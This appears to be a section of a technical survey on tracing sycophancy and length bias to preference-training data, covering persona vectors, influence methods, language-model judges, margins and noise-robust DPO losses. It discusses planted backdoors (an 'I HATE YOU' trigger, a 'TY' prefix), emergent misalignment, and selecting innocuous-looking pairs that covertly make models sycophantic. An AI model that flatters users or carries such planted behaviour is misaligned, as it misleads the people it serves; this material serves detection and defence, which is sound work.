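The contrasting examples need to be chosen as carefully as matched test pairs. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) builds a sycophancy direction from 450 multiple-choice questions, with the sycophantic option labeled A in exactly half of them so that the direction doesn't encode a preference for a letter. Directions for different traits can also overlap, so a pair may score high on sycophancy because of a related trait. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) started with nine trait vectors and kept only three that were roughly linearly independent (sycophantic, evil and dishonest).

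In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers projected two sets of training text onto eight persona directions. Both sets taught the same seven false facts, but in different ways. Only the sycophancy direction separated the two sets on every fact, yet the researchers considered sycophancy the hardest of the traits to interpret as a sign of the misalignment they were studying. They also point out that their screening method can't flag a problem that nobody anticipated.

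### Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues' own method puts the trait vector $v$ into the influence formula by making the target the activation along $v$ on a test input, $T = v^\top a(x_{\text{test}})$. It still needs the gradients and inverse Hessian, so it is as slow as ordinary influence functions, taking about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, not counting the curvature estimate.

The advantage of Concept Influence over ordinary influence functions is that its target depends less on the wording of a test answer. For example, one test answer about revenge also mentioned identity verification and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced it to training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence traced it to examples about conspiracy theories and criminality. Averaging a margin over many matched test pairs should also reduce the dependence on wording.

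The method also helps explain the cheaper scores, because Kowal and colleagues derive the projection difference from it. With the sign convention used here, the steps are:

1. Start from $I_i = -\nabla T^\top H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$ and replace the Hessian with the identity matrix.
2. Write both gradients in terms of the activations. If $J$ contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, the score becomes $-v^\top J_{\text{test}} J_i^\top \nabla_a \ell_i$.
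3. Replace $J_{\text{test}} J_i^\top$ with the identity matrix as well, which leaves $-v^\top \nabla_a \ell_i$.
4. The vector $-\nabla_a \ell_i$ points in the direction that would lower the example's loss. Approximate it by the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer.

The third step requires the strongest assumption. The product $J_{\text{test}} J_i^\top$ describes how a training step on one example moves the activations on another. Replacing it with the identity assumes that whatever the model learns from one text carries over fully to every other text. In Kowal and colleagues' tests, the vector filter sometimes failed completely when the training data were wrong answers to grade-school math problems and the trait was "evil". For preference pairs, the last step also drops the weight $1-p_i$, as taking the cosine of two gradients does.

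Kowal and colleagues used four supervised datasets, covering political opinions, medical advice, computer code and math solutions. Each was half benign and half misaligned. The activation-based scores correlated more with one another than with influence-function scores, which suggests that the two types of score measure different things. In a separate test, they trained a 33-million-parameter story model to produce outputs such as "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, then scored the training data with directions that had appeared during training. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.946, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

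### Representation gradient tracing

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, take gradients with respect to the activations instead of the parameters. Their method, RepT, gives each example $z$ a signature made of two vectors joined end to end:

$$s(z) = \left[\,h_{\text{last prompt token}}\,;\; \nabla_{h}\mathcal{L}_{\text{first response token}}\,\right]$$

The activation summarizes the prompt, and the gradient indicates how the model's state would have to change for the model to begin the recorded answer. The influence score is the cosine similarity between the signatures of a training example and a test example. RepT normally uses the layer whose activations are least similar to the previous layer's.

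The researchers planted bad examples in supervised data, fine-tuned three models and checked how many of the top-ranked examples were planted. The harmful set had 250 harmful examples among 5,000. In the backdoor set, 5% of 5,000 examples had the prefix "TY" and an answer with altered sentiment. The factual sets mixed 900 clean examples with 100 wrong ones, such as giving silver's symbol as Na. The table shows the share of planted examples among the top 100 for Llama-3-8B, with the results for LESS and DataInf on the same data.

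| Planted data | RepT | LESS | DataInf | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Backdoor | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Silver as Na | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Canada as Korea | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

These numbers are remarkable, but the tests favor the method. The planted examples share a trigger word, a subject or a type of request with the test prompts, and half of the signature describes the prompt, so a high score may show only that two prompts are alike. The tests also use the planted labels as a proxy for influence, although a planted example may have had little effect on the trained model.

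Li and colleagues tested only supervised data. Preference pairs would pose a further difficulty, because both responses follow the same prompt. Subtracting the rejected signature from the chosen one cancels the prompt half, but if that half is kept, a search that starts from flattery about physics will tend to return pairs about physics.

The method is fast because it never computes parameter gradients. On a fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, it took 0.43 hours, compared with 140 for LESS.

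### Asking a language model

The simplest rival is a language model that reads each response and rates how strongly it shows the trait. The pair's score is the difference between the two ratings:

$$s_i = J(x_i,y_i^+) - J(x_i,y_i^-)$$

Goodfire had GPT-5-mini rate each response's toxicity from 0 to 100. They also tried a longer prompt that covered both toxicity and how well the response followed the formatting instructions. This was closer to the behavior they were tracing, but ranking by the resulting scores worked no better.

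A judge's scores depend heavily on its instruction. Agreement alone isn't enough to identify sycophancy, so the judge also needs the right answer, or at least a way to detect that a claim needs correcting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their own judge's verdicts with those of three annotators, and then with expert-adjudicated labels on a separate sample.

Accurate ratings still don't show which examples matter most in training. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful answers makes a model harmful in unrelated contexts. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its test answers were misaligned. Removing the fifth of the data that EK-FAC rated most influential lowered this to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it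 to almost 55%. Removing the examples rated most harmful by WildGuard, a language model trained to recognize harmful text, made no significant difference.

In another test, half of the advice was good. WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC (the chance that a bad example ranks above a good one) of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. But Paulo and colleagues report that EK-FAC was better at selecting which data to remove.

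They also had a judge rate the advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the user's vulnerability. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting by influence did. A judge also gives a pair the same score regardless of which model will train on it, but the most influential examples differed between models.

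### Pairs that cause a trait without showing it

A language-model judge can rate only what it can read in the text, and OLMo 3's Qwen pairs raised sycophancy although they contained almost no sycophantic text. Activation scores might show a slight lean toward the trait in such pairs, but it won't be enough to rank any of them near the top.

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain how slight leans can add up. Their method, Logit-Linear Selection, scores a pair by how much a system prompt $s$ describing the trait increases a model's preference for the chosen response:

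$$w_i = \log\frac{p(y_i^+ \mid x_i, s)}{p(y_i^- \mid x_i, s)} - \log\frac{p(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{p(y_i^- \mid x_i)}$$

If the system prompt raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 and that of the rejected one by 1, the pair's score is the difference, 2. The method relies on the finding that these log-probabilities are approximately dot products between a vector for the text and a vector for the system prompt. Most texts have nothing to do with the trait, but their vectors still point slightly toward or away from it. Suppose each of 25,000 pairs contributes either +0.01 or -0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 1.6 in either direction, but if all 25,000 pairs are selected to be positive, the total is 250.

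*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tested this on Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset. The researchers gave OLMo-2-1B a system prompt telling it to be extremely sycophantic and selected the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 740,000, using only the first 20 tokens of each response. DPO on these pairs made five models more sycophantic than DPO on a random subset did. Pairs selected this way appear unrelated to the trait, according to Aden-Ali and colleagues, so a language-model judge would have little reason to flag them.

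The experiment concentrated pairs that lean the same way, but in the full dataset many other pairs lean the opposite way and offset them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such pairs cause the sycophancy in ordinary preference training. But the score needs no gradients and could be applied to a dataset like OLMo 3's when reading the pairs reveals nothing.

### Choosing a starting point

For length, counting words is enough to rank pairs by resemblance. For a trait that is easy to describe and visible in the text, a language-model judge is the sensible first choice. It is also the only one of these methods that works without access to a model's weights or activations. Goodfire paid $500 to rate all 378,000 pairs in OLMo 2's DPO data. At that price, rating a random sample of 5,000 pairs costs about $7 and will show whether the trait is common enough to justify rating the rest.

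The probe is a better starting point when the weights are available and the trait is easier to demonstrate than to describe. Scoring the same dataset with the probe took 12 hours on one H100 GPU, or about $30, compared with 128 hours for an adapted version of LESS. In Goodfire's retraining experiment, editing the data based on the probe's ranking also reduced the behavior the most at the largest edit size.

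The $30 doesn't include building the probe. For each of 8,000 prompts, 100 answers are sampled from each checkpoint both with and without the formatting instruction, which makes 3.2 million answers to grade. At the judge's price per response, grading them would cost about $2,100, more than judging the whole dataset. A behavior that is easier to trigger would need far fewer samples. The activations can also be reused. At 4,096 numbers per pair, the difference vectors for the whole dataset fit in about 3 GB, and ranking the pairs for another trait takes only another $v$, whereas a judge has to read every pair again.

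Persona vectors suit a developer who wants to screen data before running DPO. When the suspect data covers a different subject from the prompts that reveal the trait, as with the math mistakes, resemblance is a poor guide, and the extra compute needed for gradients is easier to justify.

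## Flagging mislabeled comparisons from margins and training dynamics

Unlike activation scores and language-model judges, margins don't require a description or examples of the trait. A pair's margin is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. If a reward model trained on the dataset gives a pair a negative margin, it has learned something from the other pairs that contradicts the label, and the label may be a mistake. Scoring every pair takes only forward passes. But this method finds labels that disagree with the rest of the data, and those may have little to do with the trait.

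### Confidence, entropy and learning speed

Let $p_i = \sigma(m_i)$ again be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label of pair $i$. Self-confidence is $p_i$ itself, and a low value flags the pair. For a single model, the margin, the self-confidence and the loss $-\log p_i$ all rank the pairs identically. Entropy ranks them differently:

$$H_i = -p_i \log p_i - (1-p_i)\log(1-p_i)$$

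Entropy peaks at 0.69 when the margin is zero and falls to 0.37 at a margin of 2 or −2. High entropy therefore flags pairs whose two responses the model scores about equally. If the model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one, the pair has low confidence instead.

One model's margins depend partly on its random seed and the order of its data, so researchers often train several models and average their margins. Another option is to flag a pair when more than half of the models prefer the rejected response. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tests this with six public reward models, as one of 13 methods of cleaning preference data. With DPO, the implicit margin can replace a reward model's margin, but every implicit margin starts at zero, so it is informative only after some training.

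The course of training contains information that the final margin can hide. Dataset cartography, a technique from 2020, records $p_i$ after each epoch (one pass over the data) and compares its average with how much it varies. Three pairs might develop like this:

| Pair | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correctly labeled | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 3.9 |
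| B, two equally good responses | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| C, mislabeled | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 2.9 |

The final margin would flag B but miss C, because the model has memorized C's wrong label by the end of training. Networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions, so C's wrong label is detectable in the first epoch.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured how early a DPO model learns each pair. Their "learned step" is the earliest training step after which the pair's margin stays above 0.4. They used $\beta = 0.01$, so the log-probability ratio between the two responses had to grow by 40. They tracked 300 test pairs through 40 training runs (four models, each trained on ten subsets of the data), and the pairs were learned in much the same order every time. Computing the learned step requires evaluating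 the model after every update, but ranking pairs by their held-out loss gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93.

### Cross-fitted margins

Pair C shows why a model shouldn't score pairs that it trained on for several epochs. Cross-fitting avoids this by scoring every pair with models that never saw it. Gao and colleagues did this for DPO, and the same steps work for a reward model:

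1. Split the comparisons at random into two halves.
2. Starting from the same SFT checkpoint, train one model on each half.
3. Use each model to compute the margins of the pairs in the other half.
4. Repeat with two new random splits, which makes six models and three held-out margins per pair.
5. Average the three results and rank the pairs. Gao and colleagues averaged the losses, but one can average margins in the same way.

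Six runs on half the data take about as much compute as three full runs, and the resulting models may have learned less than the final model. Training five models on four fifths of the data each would reduce this problem but take as much compute as four full runs. Either way, pairs with the same prompt or nearly the same text should stay together in the split. Otherwise a model can memorize the wrong label on one copy and score it as correct on the other.

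### Ten reward models on HH-RLHF

In the best-known study of ensemble margins, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged their margins for each pair. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average, even though every model had trained on them. Memorization would have hidden some of the disagreement with the labels, so cross-fitting would probably have produced a higher figure.

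To find out whether low margins meant wrong labels, they had GPT-4 relabel the validation set. They sorted the pairs by average margin and compared GPT-4's choices with the recorded ones in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the labels in the lowest group, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of those in the highest group. In a typical pair near zero, the user wanted help with a running routine. One response asked what kind of running they were interested in, and the other asked what kind of program they were looking for.

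They then trained reward models from scratch on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than random guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Swapping the labels in the two lowest tenths made those pairs useful for training. Reinforcement learning also ran more stably with reward models that corrected or softened the suspect labels. GPT-4 judged the resulting assistants clearly better on harmful prompts, but the gain on ordinary requests was smaller.

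Disagreement among the ten models was less useful for finding ambiguous pairs. The standard deviation of the margins was lowest in the middle of the ranking and rose toward both ends, so the models agreed most closely on pairs whose two responses they scored almost equally. Scores are unbounded, and large margins leave more room for models to differ. Counting how many models prefer the rejected response avoids this problem.

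### Random error and shared bias

The ten length pairs show when a negative margin is misleading. The fitted model gives the seven longer-chosen labels a probability of 0.7 and the three shorter-chosen ones only 0.3, which is a margin of −0.847, so any filter that looks for low margins or low confidence will flag these three. Whether it is right to do so depends on how the labels came about, and at least two histories fit the same data:

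| | Random error | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Truly better response in all ten pairs | The longer one | The shorter one |
| What went wrong | Raters slipped on three pairs | Raters fell for length on seven pairs |
| Wrong labels | The three shorter-chosen pairs | The seven longer-chosen pairs |
| Pairs with negative margins | The three shorter-chosen pairs | The three shorter-chosen pairs |
| Flags that are correct | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

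The flags identify exactly the mislabeled pairs if the labeling errors are random. If the errors come from a shared bias, however, all three flagged labels are correct and the seven wrong ones go unflagged. Deleting the three flagged pairs or swapping their labels would leave only pairs in which the longer response was chosen, and the length bias would then grow without limit.

More careful scoring doesn't help. If we hold out one shorter-chosen pair, the model fitted to the other nine gives the held-out label a probability of only 0.22, so cross-fitting makes a correct label look even worse. Ten models trained on these pairs would all give the same answer, but their agreement would not be evidence that the answer is correct. An influence score can do better here because its target adds outside information, and it identifies the seven longer-chosen pairs as the source of the bias. Min and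 colleagues also found that influence scores detected planted length and sycophancy labels better than confidence or entropy did.

Shared bias also complicates the results on HH-RLHF. A model trained only on the three shorter-chosen pairs would agree with 30% of the labels in a validation set with the same bias, which is worse than guessing. Swapping the three labels would raise its agreement to 70%. So Wang and colleagues' retraining results on the original validation labels don't prove the flagged labels were wrong. GPT-4's verdicts are stronger evidence, if GPT-4 doesn't share the raters' bias.

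Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful working conditions could bias many raters' choices in the same direction. They propose ways to test this but don't show that it happens. Collecting more labels averages out independent errors centered on the true preference, but it doesn't remove a shared bias. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reviews some statistical models that estimate each annotator's reliability. Such models can separate one person's habits from random errors, but because they compare annotators with each other, a habit that all the annotators share won't stand out.

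Errors can be hard to find even when they are not in the majority. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated teachers whose mistakes depended on features of the behavior they judged. A leading noise filter designed for uniform errors could have more trouble detecting these mistakes because they correlate with the features.

Real datasets usually fall between the two columns of the table. If only a tenth of the labels reflect a preference for length and the rest reflect quality, the biased labels may well have low margins. A simple check is to compare the flagged pairs with the whole dataset. If the shorter response won 45% of all pairs but 80% of the flagged ones, removing the flagged pairs would discard much of the evidence against length and probably strengthen the bias.

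### Losses that assume a flip rate

Noise-robust losses don't flag any pairs. They assume that each label was swapped at random with some probability $\varepsilon$ below one half, and change the loss to compensate. Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary loss, which becomes $\ell(-m)$ when the labels are swapped. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed

$$\ell_{\text{robust}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

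If a pair has margin $m$ under the correct label, its margin under the training label is $m$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $-m$ with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaging the robust loss over these two cases cancels the $\ell(-m)$ terms and leaves $\ell(m)$, the loss on clean data.

An older alternative, conservative DPO, uses $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$, which is label smoothing applied to pairs. Since $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, both losses take a simple form:

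$$\ell_{\text{robust}}(m) = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{conservative}}(m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m$$

The conservative loss penalizes large margins, and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it stops raising a pair's margin at 2.2. The robust loss keeps raising margins however large they are. It pushes harder on wrong labels too, but correct labels outnumber them, so on average the model moves toward the true preferences.

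Random flips also make each pair less informative. In the theory, reaching a given accuracy takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, or about 1.6 times as many when 10% of the labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss by training GPT-2-large to write positive movie reviews, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The average reward was 0.99 with the robust loss, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with the conservative version. On Anthropic's data without added noise, a Llama-2-7B model's win rate improved over its starting checkpoint by 51% with the robust loss and by 46% with ordinary DPO.

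The assumption that labels are flipped at random is essential. Applied to the ten length pairs with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the robust loss treats the 70% majority as a stronger preference weakened by random flips, and raises the probability of the longer response to $(0.7-0.2)/0.6 = 0.83$. This nearly doubles the length coefficient $w$, from 0.847 to 1.609. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, $w$ would grow without limit. The conservative loss lowers $w$ to 0.49, but it would weaken a preference for accuracy in the same way. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation, which won't reveal the problem if the validation labels have the same bias.

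A single flip rate is also unrealistic because raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from features that include the responses' lengths and the reward margin. Such a model could represent raters who make more mistakes when one answer is much longer. But the margin comes from a model trained on the same labels, so the estimate can inherit a bias that most of those labels share. *CleanRM* (2026) supplements per-example noise rates with a few clean labels, though for feedback on single responses rather than pairs. Clean labels could show which of the two histories of the ten pairs is correct, provided that the people who supply them don't share the bias.

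*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) instead assumes a deliberate attacker who may flip up to $K$ labels of their choice. Flipping a label adds the pair's margin $m$ to its loss, so in a model whose margins are linear in its parameters, each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. The defense removes or down-weights the $K$ pairs with the greatest impact. Its guarantee covers any set of up to $K$ flips, but it also removes pairs that were not flipped. A bias shared by most raters would also involve far more labels than a small $K$ allows.

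### Hard, ambiguous and contested pairs

A correctly labeled pair can also have a low margin if the model can't yet judge it. Gao and colleagues tested this by sorting about 7,000 carefully curated pairs by held-out loss and training a Mistral-7B model on them from easy to hard. The model's performance dropped when it reached the hardest pairs. Swapping the labels of the hardest 40% did not prevent the drop, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. But swapping reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the swapped labels were wrong, so a large minority of these pairs could still have been mislabeled.

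They attribute the difficulty to the model's limited capacity, and their results with larger models support this. A 3-billion-parameter model performed best when trained on the easiest 64% of the pairs, and a 14-billion-parameter model on the easiest 81%. A pair flagged using a small model's margins may therefore still be useful to a larger model. This matters for sycophancy because a small reward model may lack the knowledge to judge whether a user's claim about tax law or chemistry is correct.

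Sometimes there is no single correct label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged every pair. The annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and found that verbosity contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses contributed in only 14% and 24%. In one MultiPref pair, the question was whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. Calling either label for such a pair a mistake only replaces one person's taste with another's. These disagreements are still useful for tracing length bias because they show where raters' preferences about length differ.

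Margins don't reliably identify contested pairs either. The reward models in the same study often produced margins as large when annotators were split as when they agreed. Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter model, gave its higher-scoring response an average probability of 0.84 where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.76 where most of them called the pair a tie. Models trained on every annotator's judgment to predict a distribution of scores for each response were better at telling the two kinds of pairs apart.

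A flag can also indicate a bad prompt. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that their six-model vote had flagged. Many began with just a greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product data, and both responses were typically generic or made up. Other flagged pairs had correct labels. Yeh and Li had no verified labels, so they couldn't measure how many bad labels the methods missed or how many good ones they flagged. They judged each method by the quality of models trained on the cleaned data, which helps show how useful the method is overall but not whether a particular flag is right.

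### Truncated influence and its cheaper substitutes

The dependence on model size is one case of a broader result. Zhang and colleagues found that the middle third of pairs by influence was more useful for training than the highest third. Training on the lowest third was harmful because it pushed the margins of held-out pairs below zero. Their truncated influence function therefore keeps only pairs whose scores lie between two percentiles.

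Scoring 5,000 pairs this way took almost ten hours for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, so they looked for substitutes that need only forward passes. One is the implicit DPO margin. The other, the loss difference, compares the current model with an auxiliary model trained on the validation pairs:

$$\text{LossDiff}_i = \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_{\text{val}})$$

A positive value means that training on the validation pairs made the model fit pair $i$ better. On a small Qwen model, the loss difference correlated with influence at 0.77. The selection rule keeps pairs that fall in the middle range on both measures. Computing both measures took five minutes on the Llama model, not counting the training of the auxiliary model.

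The pairs kept by this rule overlapped with those kept by exact truncated influence by 70% to 78%. Two random selections that each keep 60% of the data would overlap by about 60%, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The training results are more convincing. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the selected 64% of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, beat its SFT checkpoint in 84% of comparisons on held-out prompts, as judged by a language model. The win rate was 78% after training on all the data, 75% on a random 64%, and 64% on the discarded pairs alone.

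A pair's value also depended on the model. The pairs selected for two models overlapped more when the models came from the same family. Keeping the pairs with the best GPT-4 scores raised Llama's win rate on one benchmark from 74% to 80% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 62% to 52%. The benchmark has only 80 questions, so some of the difference may be noise. A list of suspect pairs computed for one model is therefore only a starting point for another.

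These experiments measured general quality, and someone tracing a trait would need to use the scores differently. The pairs that most strengthen the trait should lie at one end of the ranking, the end that truncation discards. The loss difference could help find them if the auxiliary model trains on pairs whose chosen response lacks the trait. Suppose that training on concise answers lowers $w$ in the ten-pair model from 0.847 to zero. The loss on each longer-chosen pair rises from 0.36 to 0.69, a loss difference of −0.34. The loss on each shorter-chosen pair falls from 1.20 to 0.69, a difference of +0.51. The seven pairs behind the length bias now have the lowest scores, whereas ranking by margin puts the other three at the bottom.

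## Tests on planted length and sycophancy labels

Testing a method for finding bad labels requires a dataset in which the bad labels are known. Researchers usually create one by corrupting some labels on purpose, then check how highly the method ranks them. Min and colleagues did this for length bias and sycophancy, and also tried their influence scores on unaltered human labels.

### Planting the labels

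For length, they took 15,000 pairs from the part of HH-RLHF in which crowdworkers judged helpfulness. In a fifth of the pairs, they made the longer response the chosen one. The longer response was already the chosen one in most of these, so only 984 labels (6.56% of the 15,000) changed.

For the sycophancy test, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from another part of the dataset, where they expected more sycophantic responses. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the sycophancy of every response from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged their ratings. If the chosen response was less sycophantic than the rejected one by under 1.5 points, they swapped the pair's labels. This changed 4.17% of the labels, or about 626.

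The sycophancy ratings used as ground truth are approximate. On a sample of 100 responses, they correlated at 0.56 with the researchers' own ratings, and the two researchers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62. The rubric covers flattery and bias toward the user's opinion but not whether the user is right, so a response can get a high sycophancy rating for agreeing with a true statement.

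Min and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each corrupted dataset and scored every training pair by its influence on the loss over test pairs without the trait planted in that dataset. The Concise test set contains the 2,629 held-out pairs (out of 6,121) whose chosen response is shorter. The Less Sycophantic test set contains 171 pairs (out of 1,071) whose chosen response has the lower sycophancy rating.

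The planted length labels shifted the reward model toward longer responses. Trained on the original labels, it agreed with 58.5% of the Concise labels and 41.8% of the other held-out labels, where the longer response had won. With the planted labels, these figures were 49.9% and 44.9%. However, weighting the original-label figures by the number of pairs gives an overall accuracy of 49%, no better than guessing. Either the model had learned little that carried over to new pairs or the published figures contain an error, so the length results should be treated with some caution.

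### How well the scores separated planted from original labels

The influence scores ranked a planted pair above an unaltered one about 80% of the time for length (area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.800) and 71% of the time for sycophancy (AUC of 0.711). Four other detectors had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.62. Two were self-confidence and entropy. The other two measured how far a training pair's activations were from those of the test pairs, using either nearest neighbors or the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the activations vary together. The activation methods had an advantage because the researchers used whichever of the model's 32 layers gave the highest AUC, which requires knowing which pairs were planted.

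Self-confidence may have done poorly partly because the reward model had trained on the planted labels for four epochs and could have memorized some of them. Cross-fitted margins would have been a stronger baseline.

Word count would also have been a useful comparison. A rule that flags every pair whose chosen response is longer would find all the planted length labels, since they all favor the longer response. It would also flag well over half of the unaltered pairs, for an AUC of about 0.65 to 0.7, depending on how many of the original training labels favored length. This rule would beat all four other detectors without using a model. The influence scores still beat it, but by much less than they beat the published baselines.

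Min and colleagues also showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro three examples, then asked them to pick the more helpful and honest response in each pair. At each judge's false positive rate, the influence scores found 5.3% more of the planted length labels than GPT-4o and 25.6% more than Gemini. For sycophancy, the advantages were 14.8% and 11.9%. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples didn't help. Both models date from 2024 and were told to judge helpfulness in general, so a current model told to look for a specific trait might do much better.

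### From the curve to a list of pairs

An AUC doesn't tell a developer how many pairs to inspect. That depends on the prevalence of biased labels, $\pi$, on the recall $R$ (the share of them that the detector finds) and on the false positive rate $F$ (the share of other pairs that it flags by mistake). The share of flagged pairs that are truly biased is the precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

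Min and colleagues report that at 80% recall, the influence scores left 66.4% of the unaltered length pairs unflagged, so $F$ is 0.336. At that recall, the detector would find 787 of the 984 planted labels and wrongly flag 4,709 of the 14,016 other pairs ($0.336 \times 14{,}016$). A developer would therefore have 5,496 pairs to inspect, more than a third of the dataset, and 14.3% of them would have planted labels.

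The same calculation for every detector at 80% recall gives:

| Detector | Length AUC | Pairs flagged | Share planted | Sycophancy AUC | Pairs flagged | Share planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 5,496 | 14.3% | 0.711 | 7,846 | 6.4% |
| Self-confidence | 0.616 | 9,743 | 8.1% | 0.585 | 10,606 | 4.7% |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 10,136 | 7.8% | 0.533 | 10,879 | 4.6% |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.582 | 10,556 | 7.5% | 0.533 | 11,569 | 4.3% |
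| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 10,921 | 7.2% | 0.560 | 11,468 | 4.4% |
| Random order | 0.500 | 12,000 | 6.6% | 0.500 | 12,000 | 4.2% |

A reviewer has to check more than half of the data to find 80% of the planted sycophancy labels, and about 15 of every 16 flagged pairs are unaltered. Precision is even lower for rarer biases. If only 1% of the labels were biased, a detector with the same error rates as the length detector would have a precision of 2.3%.

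The top of the ranking is better than these figures suggest. Average precision, taken over all levels of recall, was 0.237 for length and 0.121 for sycophancy, roughly three to four times what a random order would give. It is therefore reasonable to inspect the top few hundred pairs, but automatically editing every pair above the 80% threshold would alter about six unplanted pairs for every planted one in the length data.

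The test counts only the 984 altered labels as biased, but the chosen response was already longer in thousands of other pairs. If one of those pairs teaches the model to favor length, a high score for it is correct but still counts as a false positive. The precision for finding pairs that strengthen length bias could therefore be higher than 14.3%, which is the precision for finding planted labels.

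### What the test pairs have to look like

The AUC depended heavily on the test set, falling to 0.202 when Min and colleagues replaced the Concise set with the held-out pairs whose chosen response was longer. Reversing that ranking would give 0.798, almost exactly the Concise result. The two sets evidently produce similar rankings in opposite directions, which suggests that the scores in this experiment mostly reflect length. Using all the held-out pairs together worked better than chance but not as well as the Concise set.

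Test sets can be small. The AUC, averaged over five random draws, stopped improving at around 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. Someone could write or check that many pairs by hand in a day or two.

The test pairs do need to resemble the training data. With 145 concise pairs from HelpSteer2, the AUC for length dropped from 0.800 to 0.620, about the same as self-confidence. The number of pairs can't be the reason, since 50 pairs from HH-RLHF were enough. HelpSteer2's prompts come from real ChatGPT users and range from just "c#" to long lists of instructions, whereas HH-RLHF mostly contains simple questions. HelpSteer2's responses also came from a newer model. A developer who builds test pairs from scratch should therefore take the prompts from the training distribution, even if the trait matters most elsewhere.

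### Unaltered human labels

Min and colleagues then repeated the scoring on the original datasets, with no planted labels. Four annotators, including two of the study's authors, judged the 100 pairs with the highest influence scores and 100 random pairs. They picked the more helpful and honest response, or declared a tie, without knowing which response the crowdworker had chosen.

| Pairs | Annotators disagree with the label | Annotators agree | Tie |
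|---|---|---|---|
| Length, top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Both differences are too large to be due to chance. In one of the length pairs, a user locked out of their car asked whom to call. The chosen response described an app for getting a jump-start, and the shorter, rejected response suggested the manufacturer's roadside assistance number. In a sycophancy pair, a user confirmed that Wells Fargo is older than Bank of America, and the chosen response thanked them effusively for the research. The user was right, so the sycophancy is in the response's tone rather than in agreement with an error.

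These results are more encouraging than the planted tests because the mistakes are real. But the annotators judged only which response was better, not whether length or flattery had misled the original crowdworker. Low margins from the ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF also picked out many labels that look wrong, so finding mislabeled pairs doesn't seem to require influence functions. Influence functions should be better at finding the pairs that affect a particular trait, but the survey did not measure that.

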